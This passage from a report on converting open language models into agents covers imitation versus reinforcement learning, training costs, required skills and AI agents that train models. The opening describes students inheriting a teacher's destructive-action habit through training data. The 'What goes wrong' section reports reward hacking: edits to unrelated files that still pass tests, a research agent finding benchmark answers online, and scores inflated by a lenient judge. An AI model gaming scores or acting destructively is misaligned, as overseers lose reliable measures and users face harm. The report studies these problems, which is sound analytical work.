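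The experiment shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Dang and colleagues planted the fault on purpose and could not find what in the data carried it. Results varied widely between training seeds. In a simpler test where the model only chose an action, the three students chose a destructive one first in 9%, 38% and 60% of trials. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of real command-line tasks, a similar habit appeared in only 2 of 26 tasks. A teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase did not pass on that behaviour.

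The evidence is also weaker for the usual conversion, in which teacher and student come from different model families, as with GLM and Qwen in SERA. When Dang and colleagues trained a Qwen student on a Llama teacher's plans, the student chose destructive actions first in 25.5% of trials, against 16.2% before training, but one of the three seeds fell well below the starting rate. If such transfer occurs in practice, a release certificate can't cover it, because the model learns the habit from the teacher's data after release. Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations, since inspecting the training data is not enough.

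## How does reinforcement learning turn a model into an agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts rather than on somebody else's runs, as imitation does. The trainer therefore does not need a teacher, but does need tasks that a program can score and a model that already solves some of them.

### One training step

To train on the calendar bug, the program sets up eight identical copies of the old library and starts the model on the bug report in each. The weights are the same every time, but the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the attempts diverge. In one, the model reproduces the error before editing anything. In another, it rewrites the wrong function. When an attempt ends, the program runs the tests and records a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight attempts pass.

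The goal is to raise the average reward,

J(θ) = E[r(τ)]

where θ stands for the weights, τ for a rollout that the model produces with those weights, r(τ) for its reward, and E for the average over tasks and rollouts. A pass or a fail gives no direct hint about which weights to change, because it doesn't vary smoothly with them. The probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens do vary smoothly, and policy-gradient methods work through those. After each batch of attempts, the program adjusts the weights to lower

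loss = − Σ A × log p

This is the supervised loss, except that the model now generates the tokens itself and the advantage, A, replaces the fixed weight. A measures how much better an attempt did than expected. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Tool outputs again contribute nothing to the loss.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for language models, takes the expected result from the other attempts at the same task. For attempt i in a group,

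A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where m is the group's mean reward and s its standard deviation. With two successes in eight, m is 0.25 and s is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58.

Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so a pointless file search in a successful attempt becomes more probable along with the repair. Training separates the two only over thousands of attempts. Helpful commands appear more often in successes than in failures, so the updates that raise their probability eventually outweigh those that lower it.

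Two public training runs, Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) and the one in *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks per step, 512 in total. Both dropped the division by s. Dividing by s gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts have the same result, so a lone success in eight would get +2.65, while a success in an evenly split group would get +1. Both runs also compared each attempt with the mean of the other seven, which in the calendar example gives a success +0.86 and a failure −0.29. Both removed a term, common in such training, that penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, so no part of the loss holds the model near its behaviour on release.

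### Where the first successes come from

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight succeed. Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, give the chance that a group contains both outcomes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

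At a success rate of 25%, about 90% of groups are informative. At 1%, only about 8% are, so the trainer runs about thirteen tasks, or more than a hundred attempts, to get one informative group. The share of informative groups peaks at a 50% success rate and falls to 57% at a 90% success rate.

The formula assumes the same success rate on every task, but in real task sets the rate varies. Cao and colleagues began with Qwen3-32B, which solves 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If it had the same chance on every training task, about seven tasks in a batch of 64 would yield no success. When they gave the model only a command line, as many as 50 of the 64 yielded none. Either the training tasks were harder than the benchmark or the model's successes clustered on a few of them. Trainers and certifiers can therefore use an average score to predict only roughly whether reinforcement learning will start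 to improve a model.

The problem is clearer in smaller models. In Shen and colleagues' comparison for SERA, the SkyRL project's version of Qwen3-8B scored 9.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while Qwen3-8B trained on SERA's recorded runs scored 31.7%. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO on about 8,000 coding tasks, and its score rose from 5.0% to 6.2%.

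Their other model had a better start but improved little. It had eight billion parameters and its developers had already tuned it for agentic coding, yet it rose only from 26.6% to 28.0%. The choice of tasks may explain the small gain. Xu and colleagues took theirs from SWE-Gym and SWE-smith. Together AI had also tried both collections, found little improvement, and often saw groups with no successes. Its successful run used a third collection, R2E-Gym, which it says has a better progression from easy tasks to hard ones.

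### Two runs on Qwen3-32B

Together AI, a cloud company, and the Agentica research group trained DeepSWE with reinforcement learning on 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, leaving out any from codebases that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. The model could run shell commands, search, edit files and submit. It earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selection of the codebase's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Training used no examples from a teacher model. Over 200 steps, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% (42.2% when averaged over 16 evaluations).

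Cao and colleagues used the same starting model and the same number of tasks from R2E-Gym, but spent more effort on getting early successes. They built a search tool that understands the structure of code, because the untrained model tended to page through files in chunks until its context ran out. Each search result ended with a suggestion about what to look for next. When a tool call failed or the step budget ran low, the scaffold inserted a hint. After 125 training steps, their model, SA-SWE-32B, scored 39.4% in a test without the search tool, so it had learned to do at least some of what the scaffold had helped it with during training.

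The original reports don't support ranking DeepSWE, at 42.2%, above Cao and colleagues' agent, at 39.4%. Shen and colleagues list both scores among results for a context window of 32,000 tokens, but Together AI tested DeepSWE with 64,000 tokens and its own tools, while Cao and colleagues tested their agent with 40,000 tokens and only a command line and a file editor. When Cao and colleagues ran DeepSWE in their own plain loop, it scored 36.4%. Each score also comes from a single trained model, so a gap of three points in either direction may mean little.

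Reinforcement learning produces changes in behaviour that resemble those from imitation, but without demonstrations. SA-SWE-32B went from an average of 18 turns and three searches per attempt to 25 turns and four searches. DeepSWE began to write less at each step and take more steps. It used around 2,000 tokens of reasoning when it had to locate a fault and 100 to 200 when it was only scrolling through a file. Together AI also reports that DeepSWE learned to consider unusual inputs and to look for existing tests that its patch might break. The evidence for this is a set of selected examples, but there is reason to expect such behaviour because a patch that broke an existing test earned no reward.

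DeepSWE solved 42% of the issues when it was run once on each, and it solved 71% at least once in sixteen attempts. Together AI then had other models pick the most promising of the sixteen patches, partly by writing new tests for them, and reached 59%. A certifier who ran the converted model only once per issue would therefore understate what it can do for a user willing to wait for several attempts.

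Evidence of transfer beyond software is limited. Cao and colleagues say that their model generalises to other kinds of task, but the gains are small: from 18.1% to 19.4% on a search benchmark, from 15.8% to 17.0% on website navigation, and from 13.75% to 16.25% on a set of 80 command-line tasks, or two more tasks. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter model directly on operating a desktop computer, the reward on its 32 training tasks rose steadily, but accuracy on other tasks barely changed.

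### Warming a model up

If a model is too weak to succeed, a trainer can start with a supervised warm-up, in which the model learns to imitate recorded runs until some of its own attempts work, and then switch to reinforcement learning. But the recordings show the situations a competent teacher gets into, and may never include those the model reaches through its own mistakes, such as having just typed an invalid command for the third time.

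On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on its own attempts, mistakes included. For every token the student writes, the teacher supplies the token it would have written at that point, and training moves the student towards the teacher's choices. The student gets feedback at every step, even when the attempt fails completely.

Qiao and colleagues compared these warm-ups on two small students, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. One of their two test environments, ALFWorld, is a text game of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. Each warm-up lasted 40 steps and was followed by 60 steps of GRPO without a teacher. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 96.7% after on-policy distillation and 80.3% after ordinary supervised warm-up. With no warm-up and GRPO for all 100 steps, it scored 86.6%, better than after the supervised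 warm-up.

Keeping only the successful recorded runs raised that 80.3% to 87.8%. SERA found no clear benefit from such filtering, but its teacher was competent and its student trained only by imitation. Here the teacher failed more than half of the recorded tasks, and the student then had to learn from its own successes.

The student's score right after warm-up poorly predicted its later performance. On familiar tasks in the same game, the student warmed up by distillation started the second stage at 46.8%, below the 56.0% of a student warmed up with GRPO. Twenty steps later, the distilled student had gained 42 points and the GRPO student 11. Repeated invalid commands made up 3.2% of the distilled student's actions, compared with 6.8% for the GRPO student and 10.1% for a student warmed up on recorded runs. When Qiao and colleagues withheld the teacher's corrections at those repeated errors,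 the early gain shrank more than when they withheld a similar number at random.

They also prove a guarantee. Let ε measure how far the student's choices diverge from the teacher's, added up over every token of an attempt. If the teacher succeeds with probability q, the student succeeds with probability at least

q − √(ε/2)

If q is 60% and ε is 0.02, the student must succeed at least half the time, which is more than enough for GRPO. But ε grows with the length of the attempt. For a 10,000-token attempt with an average divergence of only 0.0001 per token, ε is 1, so the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. Software repairs often run longer than that. The experiments also used a simpler training loss than the one in the proof, so the evidence for the method is the measured results, which come from small models in text games.

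Imitation training before reinforcement learning has failed at least once on software tasks. Together AI trained four versions of Qwen3-32B on runs by Claude models and then applied reinforcement learning to each. None had improved after 100 steps, while a version that skipped the imitation climbed to 42%.

### What goes wrong

A model can learn to exploit any gap between what the trainer wants and what the program scores, even without anything like cunning. This is called reward hacking. In the DeepSWE project, the model sometimes wrote a correct patch early, kept editing unrelated files until time ran out, and still passed the tests. Rewarding these attempts taught it to edit at random, and as such habits built up, the average reward could collapse. Together AI responded by ignoring every attempt that ended at a time, length or step limit, so that only deliberate submissions counted.

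Cao and colleagues encountered two other cases while training an eight-billion-parameter research agent. During one evaluation, the agent found the benchmark's answers on public web pages, and they had to block several sites. They had also used a language model to judge the agent's answers during training. With that judge, its score on a set of hard questions rose from 12.6% to 18.8%. With a stricter judge, it rose from 9.2% to between 10.2% and 11.0%. Most of the apparent progress may have come from the agent learning to give answers the first judge would accept.

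Training can also go wrong for mundane reasons. When the service that summarised web pages for the research agent was overloaded, its timeouts contaminated the attempts, and the model's score dipped for several steps before recovering. Together AI found that a term often included in the training objective to encourage varied output could make the model's choices increasingly random until training collapsed. Shen and colleagues say their small team chose imitation partly because reinforcement learning is sensitive to settings and random seeds. This sensitivity also makes published successes hard to interpret. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards took Qwen3-30B-A3B from about 32% to 42.0% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but 42.0% is the peak of the training curve, and choosing the peak on the benchmark itself biases the result upward.

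Forgetting is harder to notice, because the average score can rise while it happens. Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool and saved a copy every five steps. The last of the 100 copies solved 2,808 of the held-out questions, but 4,553 had been solved by at least three copies. The model probably never learned to solve some of those reliably, since three correct answers in 100 copies is a low bar. Bian and colleagues then used the old copies as teachers in on-policy distillation, which raised average accuracy on seven question sets by 2.6 to 7.4 points, depending on the model. In one model they examined more closely, this recovered 60 of 2,000 questions and lost 45 others.

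Long attempts are also difficult because a model must use details it read many steps earlier. Xu and colleagues showed models two nearly identical records and asked which one supported a given answer. Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B did little better than guessing, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did well. Ordinary GRPO did not fix this, and it lowered the agentic coding model's score on a test of finding a sentence hidden in a long text from 68.3% to 65.5%. Adding a loss that rewards picking the right record raised the score to 71.3% and the share of software issues solved by two points. Filtering out runaway attempts to protect training may add to the problem. Cao and colleagues excluded every attempt that reached 32,000 tokens or 50 turns, so their model never learned directly from its longest attempts.

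### Getting past the teacher

A student that learns by imitation can slightly exceed its teacher, but Shen and colleagues regard the teacher's ability as roughly the limit. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the reward comes from the task. The clearest example is the household game, where the 32-billion-parameter teacher completed 24% of the unfamiliar tasks in all eight attempts. A student trained only to follow the teacher for 100 steps managed 28%, while one that followed it for 40 steps and then practised alone for 60 managed 89%. The teacher was easy to beat because it had no special training for the game, but the difference between the two students shows what practice added.

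On software tasks with models of about 32 billion parameters, however, imitation has so far done better than reinforcement learning. SERA reached 49.5% by imitation, while the two reinforcement-learning runs on the same model scored lower and cost far more. Someone converting a model of this size can download a stronger teacher, so imitation is the natural first choice, and reinforcement learning can come later for anyone who wants to surpass the teacher. Shen and colleagues think reinforcement learning may be the only way forward at the frontier, where no better model exists to copy.

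For regulators, the more important result may be that a developer can turn a model into an agent without a teacher model. Rules or company policies that kept strong models from serving as teachers would block the cheaper method, but Qwen3-32B went from 24% to around 40% by training only on its own attempts at 4,500 tasks with tests. This worked because the model could already solve some of the tasks when it was released. None of these training runs started from a large model that almost never succeeded, and the results with Qwen3-8B suggest that such a model would first need to train on another model's attempts.

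## What does the conversion cost in compute and money?

In published accounts, turning an open model of 8 to 32 billion parameters into a capable agent has cost from under $2,000 to more than $30,000. The figure depends on the method and on which expenses each team counts.

A developer who trains by imitation pays for the teacher's runs and for training the student on them, while one who uses reinforcement learning pays for the student's own attempts and the updates after each batch. Most of the money goes to renting graphics processors (GPUs), so researchers count in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). Software tasks also need ordinary servers to hold copies of each codebase and run its tests, and research tasks need a search service. The developer also pays to evaluate the result and probably for some runs she discards. Published totals usually cover the GPUs and the teacher's fees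 but omit most of the other costs.

### The price of one recorded run

Shen and colleagues, whose SERA project trained a coding agent by imitation, give the most detailed cost breakdown. They sampled 100 software trajectories and scaled them to their training length of 32,000 tokens. In a run of that length, the scaffold calls the teacher model about 35 times and resends the whole conversation each time. The teacher therefore reprocesses about 749,000 tokens, while it processes only 24,000 tokens of new tool results and generates 7,700.

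Generating one trajectory with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher costs 41 cents. Rereading accounts for 22 cents of that, even though providers charge little for text they have just processed. Writing the task and training the student bring the older SWE-smith method to 52 cents a trajectory. The same run with the open-weight GLM-4.5-Air costs under 4 cents through a commercial service, or 13 cents on rented GPUs. Training the student adds 5.6 cents in every case, which brings the GLM-4.5-Air totals to about 9 and 19 cents.

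SERA's cost breakdown lists nothing for creating tasks, although each second run depends on a first run and a written pull request. Discarding the first runs would roughly double the cost of the training data, but there is little reason to do so, because they trained the student about as well as the second runs did.

Anyone who downloads published trajectories pays only for the training. At 5.6 cents per trajectory, training on 400 costs $22 and training on 16,000 costs about $900. In SERA's experiments, training on 400 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 33.5%, and training on 16,000 raised it to 46.6%.

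A developer could instead make all 16,000 trajectories herself on rented H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre processor, at the $2 per GPU-hour that Shen and colleagues assume. Each teacher run takes 0.065 GPU-hours, or 1,040 in total, and training takes 0.028 GPU-hours per trajectory, or 448 in total. Together they take 1,488 GPU-hours and cost $2,976, which matches the published $2,987 apart from rounding. The work would take about two days on 32 GPUs, the number Shen's team had. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost $4,464. One pass over the 500 test issues would add about 33 GPU-hours, or $65 at $2 per GPU-hour, if each run used as much compute as a teacher run.

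SERA's reported cost is lower. Shen and colleagues say it took 40 GPU-days (960 GPU-hours, or $1,920) to match DeepSWE's 42.2%. Their best model, at 49.5%, used 25,000 trajectories, which would have cost about $4,300 at the 17 cents each they list for GLM-4.6 as teacher.

### Why practice costs more than copying

Shen and colleagues price both reinforcement-learning runs on Qwen3-32B at $2 per GPU-hour. Cao and colleagues used 4,601 GPU-hours ($9,202) to reach 39.4%, and DeepSWE used 9,180 GPU-hours ($18,360).

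Each attempt used little compute. At 512 attempts per training step, Cao and colleagues ran about 64,000 attempts and DeepSWE about 102,000. That works out to 4.3 and 5.4 GPU-minutes per attempt, including the weight updates, while a SERA teacher run takes 3.9 minutes. Reinforcement learning used more compute because it needed so many attempts, whereas SERA reached 39.7% with 3,000 recorded runs.

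The claim that SERA is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning comes from dividing Cao and colleagues' $9,202 by $352, an estimate Shen and colleagues read off a curve fitted to their own results. The measured points on either side of that estimate are 38.9% for $280 and 39.7% for $560, which give ratios of 33 and 16. These scores differ by less than the usual variation between random seeds, so the data support a ratio in the tens but not the exact figure. The two projects also tested their agents in different scaffolds, and SERA's figure excludes the cost of training its teacher, which someone else had already paid.

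A second claim, that SERA is 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith, is weaker because the two methods trained different students. Training an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, to 32.6% with SWE-smith cost $3,395. SERA matched that score for an estimated $60, but its student, Qwen3-32B, already scored 24.4% before training. When Shen and colleagues gave both methods the same student, the same teacher and 4,776 trajectories, SERA scored 30.0% and SWE-smith 25.3%. SERA's data were better, but some of the 57-fold saving comes from its stronger starting model.

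Estimates for higher scores are much less certain. Shen and colleagues fit their results with

score = c − a × cost^(−b)

where c is a ceiling that no amount of money would pass, a sets how far below the ceiling the curve starts, and b sets how quickly extra money stops helping. They put the ceiling at about 70%. With that ceiling, their published points imply that b is about 0.12, so halving the remaining distance to the ceiling would cost roughly 300 times as much.

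A small error in the score therefore becomes a large error in the estimated cost. Their introduction says that $9,000 would match Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight coding model that scored 50.0%. Elsewhere they give both $7,000 and $23,000 for the same set-up, and the most expensive run on the curve cost only $2,987. Their best model came within half a point of Devstral for about $4,300, which is better evidence than any of the projections. But Devstral scored higher, 59.1% to 54.2%, when both models had a longer context window.

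### Agents that search and write reports

Research tasks have no test suite, so trainers need another way to score attempts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to break a topic into smaller questions, find documents that answered them, and write a research question and a checklist from the result. A second model checked each pair. During training, a third model scored the agent's reports against the checklists, and smaller rewards covered format, citations and tool use.

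One team trained Qwen3-8B on 200 trajectories generated by GPT-5.1, which took three GPU-hours. They then ran 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on A100s, which are older and slower than H100s. They put the total at about $1,700, including $180 in fees for outside models, compared with at least $30,000 for DR Tulu, an earlier agent built on the same model. The two agents had almost identical averages over three benchmarks, at 68.3 and 68.2.

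DR Tulu used about 13 times as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as Zhu and colleagues did, because it made 6.8 times as many attempts and each took about 1.9 times as much GPU time. Zhu and colleagues credit their checklists only with reducing the number of attempts. Their attempts took less GPU time partly because they searched a local collection of documents during training, while DR Tulu had to wait for live web services. The dollar comparison also depends on prices. At $2 an hour, DR Tulu's GPUs would cost about $19,700, so the $30,000 must include a higher hourly rate, the fees for 16,000 GPT-5 trajectories, or both.

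The three GPU-hours of imitation raised the average score from 40.6 to 60.8, for about $6 of GPU time plus fees for the teacher model. Reinforcement learning then added 7.5 points for about $1,500, and the average had reached 67.1 halfway through that stage. DR Tulu's own imitation stage used 16,000 trajectories and ended at 59.9. The untrained model probably lacked the citation and layout habits that these benchmarks reward, which a few hundred examples can teach.

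In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find obscure facts on the web, starting from Qwen3.5-9B. Imitation learning took 240 GPU-hours and raised its score on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long searches, from 18.3% to 55.5%. Reinforcement learning took another 1,536 GPU-hours and raised the score to 61.6%. Imitation learning therefore produced 37 of the 43 points gained with 14% of the computing time. At $2 per GPU-hour, the two stages would cost $480 and $3,072. Running the language models that wrote and checked the training questions would add to that.

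| Run | Size of student | Task | Method | GPU-hours | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 16,000 trajectories | 32 billion | Software | Imitation | About 1,490 | $2,987 | 24.4% to 46.6% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Shen and colleagues, 25,000 trajectories | 32 billion | Software | Imitation | About 700, plus teacher fees | About $4,300 | 24.4% to 49.5% on the same |
| SWE-smith | 32 billion | Software | Imitation | Mostly teacher fees | $3,395 | 32.6% on the same |
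| Cao and colleagues | 32 billion | Software | Reinforcement learning | 4,601 | $9,202 | 24.4% to 39.4% on the same |
| DeepSWE | 32 billion | Software | Reinforcement learning | 9,180 | $18,360 | 23% to 42.2% on the same |
| Zhu and colleagues | 8 billion | Research reports | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 753 | About $1,700 | 40.6 to 68.3, average of three benchmarks |
| DR Tulu | 8 billion | Research reports | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 9,836 | At least $30,000 | 68.2 on the same |
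| Pang and colleagues | 9 billion | Web search | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,776 | About $3,550 at $2 an hour | 18.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp |

Dividing dollars by points gained would be misleading even within one benchmark, because reported baselines for the same model can differ. Shen and colleagues list untrained Qwen3-32B at 24.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while Xu and colleagues measured it at 8.4%. Starting from the lower score would make every gain from that model look 16 points larger.

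All the starting models in the table could already use tools to some degree. NVIDIA started from a base model without that practice, which took 33 billion tokens of fine-tuning to reach 57.1% on SWE-bench Verified. SERA's training cost about 57 cents per million tokens, assuming its trajectories fill the 32,000-token limit and the student model trains on each one three times. At that rate, NVIDIA's fine-tuning would cost roughly $19,000, not including the cost of the trajectories.

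Training may not be the best use of a small budget. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of improving Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 155 website tasks. Without further training, the model completed 25.0% of its attempts. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 32.9%, and a reinforcement-learning method raised it to 37.9%. Leaving the weights unchanged and having a small second model write down lessons from each attempt raised it to 57.8%. In the household game ALFWorld, fine-tuning lowered the rate from 66.4% to 58.5%, while the written lessons raised it to 88.1%.

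When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the agent, the model that wrote the lessons accounted for only about 5% of the fees. But the agent attempted each task five times and kept its lessons between attempts, so part of the benefit depends on repeating tasks. That suits someone who wants an agent for recurring jobs, but an evaluator who tests each task once would miss most of the benefit.

### What the totals leave out

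A published total normally covers only the final run, and finding the recipe can cost several times as much. Zhu and colleagues' $1,700 covers one training run of 140 steps. They also report four shorter runs with different checklists, an extension of the main run to 285 steps, which brought no improvement, and a run of 280 steps on twice as many questions. At the main run's rate of about 5.4 GPU-hours a step, all the reported runs together come to about 4,600 GPU-hours, six times the figure in the table, and any unreported runs would add to that.

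Pang and colleagues tried three versions of reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm lowered the BrowseComp score from the 55.5% reached through imitation to 47.0%, because long searches overflowed the model's context window. The second version added summaries of earlier steps and scored 55.0%. Only the third, which also corrected how the algorithm weighted the pieces of a divided attempt, improved on the imitation score. If each version used as much computing time as the third, reinforcement learning cost about $9,200 in total, rather than the $3,072 for one version.

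DeepSWE's discarded runs may have cost more than the successful one. The four versions first trained to imitate Claude ran for 100 steps each, while the successful run took 200. If every step used the same amount of compute, the four failed runs used another 18,360 GPU-hours, or about $36,700.

Shen and colleagues generated more than 200,000 trajectories in all, which would cost over $26,000 at their price for a self-hosted teacher. They also report 234 evaluation runs. Once a team publishes its recipe and data, others can skip most of this spending, so an estimate based on the first team's spending would be too high for them.

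### Larger models

The largest model in the table has 32 billion parameters, so costs for models of several hundred billion are extrapolations. The simplest assumption is that computation grows in proportion to size. SERA's training cost of 5.6 cents a trajectory would then rise to about 62 cents for a model with 357 billion parameters, the size of GLM-4.6. Training that model on 16,000 public trajectories would cost about $10,000, and training a trillion-parameter model on them would cost about $28,000.

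At that size there may be no better teacher to imitate, which leaves reinforcement learning. Scaling up the two reinforcement-learning runs in the same way gives a cost of about $100,000 to $200,000 at 357 billion parameters and $290,000 to $570,000 at a trillion.

These figures could be too high. Most open models of this size are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights, often a tenth or less, to process each token, so computation grows more slowly than the number of parameters. But spreading a model over many machines adds communication time, and attempts at harder tasks may take longer. In one case, the price of running a teacher did rise roughly in proportion to size. GLM-4.6 has just over three times as many parameters as GLM-4.5-Air, and a trajectory from it cost about three times as much through the same commercial service.

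Memory use grows with the model's total number of parameters, even if the model uses only some of them for each token. At two bytes each, 357 billion weights fill 714 gigabytes. Ordinary full fine-tuning also stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight, so it needs at least 2.9 terabytes, or 36 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A 32-billion-parameter model needs four. Some of this data can be kept in a machine's ordinary memory, which slows training, as in Zhu and colleagues' runs on a single machine with eight GPUs. An adapter avoids most of the extra storage. Renting forty H100s costs $80 an hour at the same $2 rate, so converting one of the largest open models takes several fast, well-connected machines for days, but a small company may be able to afford it.

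## How much skill does it take?

A company that can afford the machines still needs someone who can choose a model, get data, run sandboxes (isolated computers where an agent's commands can do no harm), train across several GPUs, evaluate the result, and find out why a run failed. Public software now handles most of the training and much of the evaluation. It helps less with sandboxes and little with diagnosing failures.

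### The jobs one by one

Choosing a model to train isn't automated, but a beginner can copy the choice of a team that has published its recipe. Training data for a coding agent are also easy to get, because Shen and colleagues released 200,000 trajectories and the code behind SERA.

Someone who wants to train on new tasks has to build them, with a sandbox for each. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) automated much of this for Python projects in *SWE-Next*. In 30 hours, their program ran tests before and after 102,582 past code changes and kept the 2,308 that improved the test results without breaking anything. But they say setting up sandboxes generally still takes a lot of manual work or improvised scripts.

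Liang and colleagues trained their model on eight GPUs with LLaMA-Factory, a public fine-tuning program. They report the learning rate, the batch size and other settings, so a reader could repeat the run without knowing how to choose them. Reinforcement learning is harder to set up, but public software exists for it too. BestHub's *The Bitter Lesson of Building Agentic RL in Terminal Environments* points to two programs from Alibaba, ROLL for the training and ROCK for managing sandboxes.

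Software can also do the evaluation if a public benchmark fits the task, as SWE-bench Verified does for repairing code. Someone who wants an agent to book travel may have to write their own tests.

Diagnosing failures is the hardest job to delegate, because many failures produce no error message. For example, someone who mistakenly trains the model on tool outputs will notice only by reading the model's attempts.

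### A team of five

Shen and colleagues describe their team as one researcher, two engineers and two advisors, with 32 GPUs. They say that reinforcement learning is difficult for a team of that size, and cite as evidence that recent papers on reinforcement learning for software agents average 12 or more authors. The three papers they name to support this have 9, 15 and 9 authors, an average of 11.

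Author counts are a poor measure of the skill a conversion needs. They include advisors and minor contributors, and they leave out the engineers who wrote the underlying software. The teams were also inventing methods. Cao and 14 co-authors built a training system and a code-search tool as well as an agent, and reusing that work takes fewer people. The counts do suggest that few people were doing this kind of reinforcement learning alone when these papers appeared.

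SERA's small team is better evidence, but its members worked at a research institute that develops its own language models. Their success shows that three people with the right background can find a good recipe for imitation. Running the released code should take less skill than finding the recipe, though Shen and colleagues did not test how well outsiders could use it.

### Services that run the training

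Since 2025, companies have also sold the training step as a service. Thinking Machines offers one called Tinker. According to its documentation, the customer writes a Python script that runs on an ordinary computer and contains the data, the training loop and the evaluations. The service spreads the computation over GPUs and handles hardware failures. It accepts open-weight models of one billion to more than a trillion parameters, but trains only adapters, which the company believes work as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes.

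InfoQ (2025) reported that customers can switch models by changing one line of text, and that the company has published example programs, some of them for reinforcement learning. Amazon offers reinforcement fine-tuning of open-weight models in a similar way (AWS, *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs*).

These services remove most of the work of distributed training, but customers still need suitable tasks, a way of scoring them, and the ability to recognise a bad result. The descriptions come from the sellers and don't show how often customers succeed. It also matters to a regulator that the company running a service, unlike the publisher of a public software library, processes the training data and could refuse a customer.

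### AI agents that train other models

AI agents can now do some of the diagnosis as well. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100. The agent had to find data and write training code without human help. The study used four base models, of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks.

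In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The agent's first training job was too large and timed out after almost six hours. It cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and trained again. It then traced an error to a missing configuration file, downloaded the file, and used the remaining time for a final round. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the agent's fees came to $4.62.

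The human baseline in this test is the vendors' own instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which averaged 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, up from 7.5% for the untrained models. Much of that gain probably came from getting the format right, since the untrained models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples.

Newer agents have closed part of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test and 32.0% for Kimi K3, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 32.9%. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so people could still use it for this work even if closed companies' agents were required to refuse. The highest score, 39.0%, came from TrainExplorer's own system, which gives GLM-5.2 a library of more than 300 papers on training and makes it change one component at a time. With an ordinary coding scaffold, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7%. But TrainExplorer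 kept whichever version scored best during the search, which can inflate its score.

Written guidance also helps. *AutoTrainess* (2026) turns people's experience of training models into workflows and rules for an agent to follow. In *TrainExplorer*'s comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 26.9% with this guidance and 19.0% without it. But the agent must already be capable, and *AutoTrainess* reports poor results with smaller models such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

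The PostTrainBench test closest to agency measures whether a model can write a single correct tool call. GPT-5.6 Sol's models averaged 94.4% on it, compared with 85.0% for the vendors' models. Agents need this skill, but the test does not require a model to see a result and choose the next step.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, came closer to a conversion. They gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each and 104 hours to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, with public data and no teacher model. The resulting model averaged 46.7 on six kinds of task that the agents never saw, compared with 8.7 for the base model and 48.0 for the vendor's instruction-tuned version. The gap between the agents' model and the vendor's was too small to distinguish from chance. On one of the six, the multi-step household game ALFWorld, the base model scored 0, the vendor's model 65.9 and the agents' model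 78.8.

People had prepared working code for the agents to use in imitation and reinforcement learning, including a program that trains on expert runs of the household game. That code brought the game score to 34.9 without any changes. Separate software started the jobs, stored the results and restored the agents' sessions when a machine became unavailable. The researchers had improved these tools after earlier campaigns by reading the agents' transcripts to see where the agents got stuck. Much of the skill was therefore built into software that others could reuse, though a newcomer starting from nothing would not have it.

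Without such support, agents lose more time to engineering. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026), ten models each post-trained a 30-billion-parameter base model, with up to 1,000 GPU-hours and six days on a shared cluster. All ten produced a working assistant. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap to NVIDIA's own version across 12 benchmarks, and the worst closed 32%. None of the benchmarks tested the assistants as agents.

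Three of the ten agents began by training all the weights and spent their first hours on memory errors. GLM-5.3 gave up on a standard public training program after seven hours and 39 test jobs, then wrote its own, which ran about seven times faster. Four agents filled their storage and lost jobs. Another could not submit its best model because it had cancelled the job that produced it. Using more compute did not lead to better models. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU-hours, and people rated its model above two that had taken about 1,000 GPU-hours each.

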